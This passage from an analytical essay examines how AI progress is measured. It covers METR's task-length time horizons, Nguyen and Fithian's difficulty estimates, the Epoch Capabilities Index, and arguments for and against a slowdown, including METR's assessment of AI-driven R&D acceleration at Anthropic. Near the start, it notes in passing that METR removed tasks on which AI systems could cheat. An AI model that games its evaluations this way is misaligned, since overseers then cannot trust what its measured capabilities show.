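METR avoids this by reporting task lengths instead of scores, but it still needs tasks that the best systems fail. None of its 228 tasks takes people more than 30 hours. If all 31 long tasks took 30 hours, a system with a 120-hour horizon would fail about six of them, and one with a 240-hour horizon about three. A few faulty tasks that no system could pass would make the two systems look alike. When METR revised its tasks, it removed 15 and updated 53, generally because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or systems could cheat on them.

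People had also timed only five of the 31 long tasks, so METR estimated the lengths of the rest. When it added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR then added no new models to the chart for months, although companies kept releasing them. Anyone who fitted a curve to the record horizon over that period would have found a plateau caused by a lack of harder tasks.

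Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of METR's tasks was for AI. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

They found no fault with the exponential trend itself. They also estimated each system's ability from its results without converting the estimates to minutes, and these matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length.

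Nobody knows how difficulty changes with length for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it rises steeply, the horizon could level off while ability keeps growing at the same rate. If it hardly rises, the horizon could jump from days to months after a small improvement. Fitting a logistic or exponential curve to horizons would be misleading in both cases.

### Results through November 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks to avoid the limits of single tests. Each benchmark's score follows its own S-curve, and harder benchmarks distinguish between the best systems once the easier ones no longer can. However, a point on the index has no direct meaning in hours or money.

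The index gives little sign of a plateau. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026 and found that its progress on the index had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Under the two-part model, reasoning ability passed its midpoint in June 2026 and could at most double afterwards. If the index rises roughly with the logarithm of the time horizon, as the ability scores for METR's tasks do, its growth should have been slowing by autumn. An average over a year could hide a slowdown that began in June, but METR observed no strong diminishing returns.

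METR also replaced its saturated test. In November it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the systems are weaker at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

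### Reasons to expect a slowdown

One argument for a slowdown is that reinforcement learning, which companies use to train models to reason, is taking up a growing share of computing power. In this method, a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that work. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimates that task lengths have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of all spending on computing.

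If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's computing power, the company can increase that share at most a hundredfold without buying more chips. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total. This is a good reason to expect slower growth, but not a ceiling, because a threefold rise each year is still exponential. The results through November show little sign that the slowdown has started.

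AI systems could delay the ceiling by speeding up research. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports. METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

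Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI systems cannot supply by working faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would already severely limit research. But he still finds a later bottleneck plausible. He adds that some new methods may work only in larger training runs, so progress would depend on continued growth in spending. Ge and colleagues think cost has already slowed progress in base models, though their curve could not establish the cause.

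A shortage of suitable training data is a more immediate concern. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI progress around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that it may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on one example of such work, tasks done by Epoch AI's own staff. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

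Figures from inside AI companies suggest a larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from the index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

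Naam's comparison is strong evidence against applying METR's horizons directly to everyday research, but weaker evidence of a ceiling on ability, because real requests can be vague or impossible. If more than a fifth of requests at every length were impossible, no system could reach 80% success, however capable. Naam discusses this objection. The size of the effect depends on how many such requests the companies' data contain.

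Even the slower growth forecast in *METR Time Horizons* would bring large changes on tasks that a computer can check. The time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026. It would reach a working month in about spring 2028 if it tripled each year, or in about spring 2027 if it grew tenfold each year. Both dates fall within the five years METR allowed in 2025.
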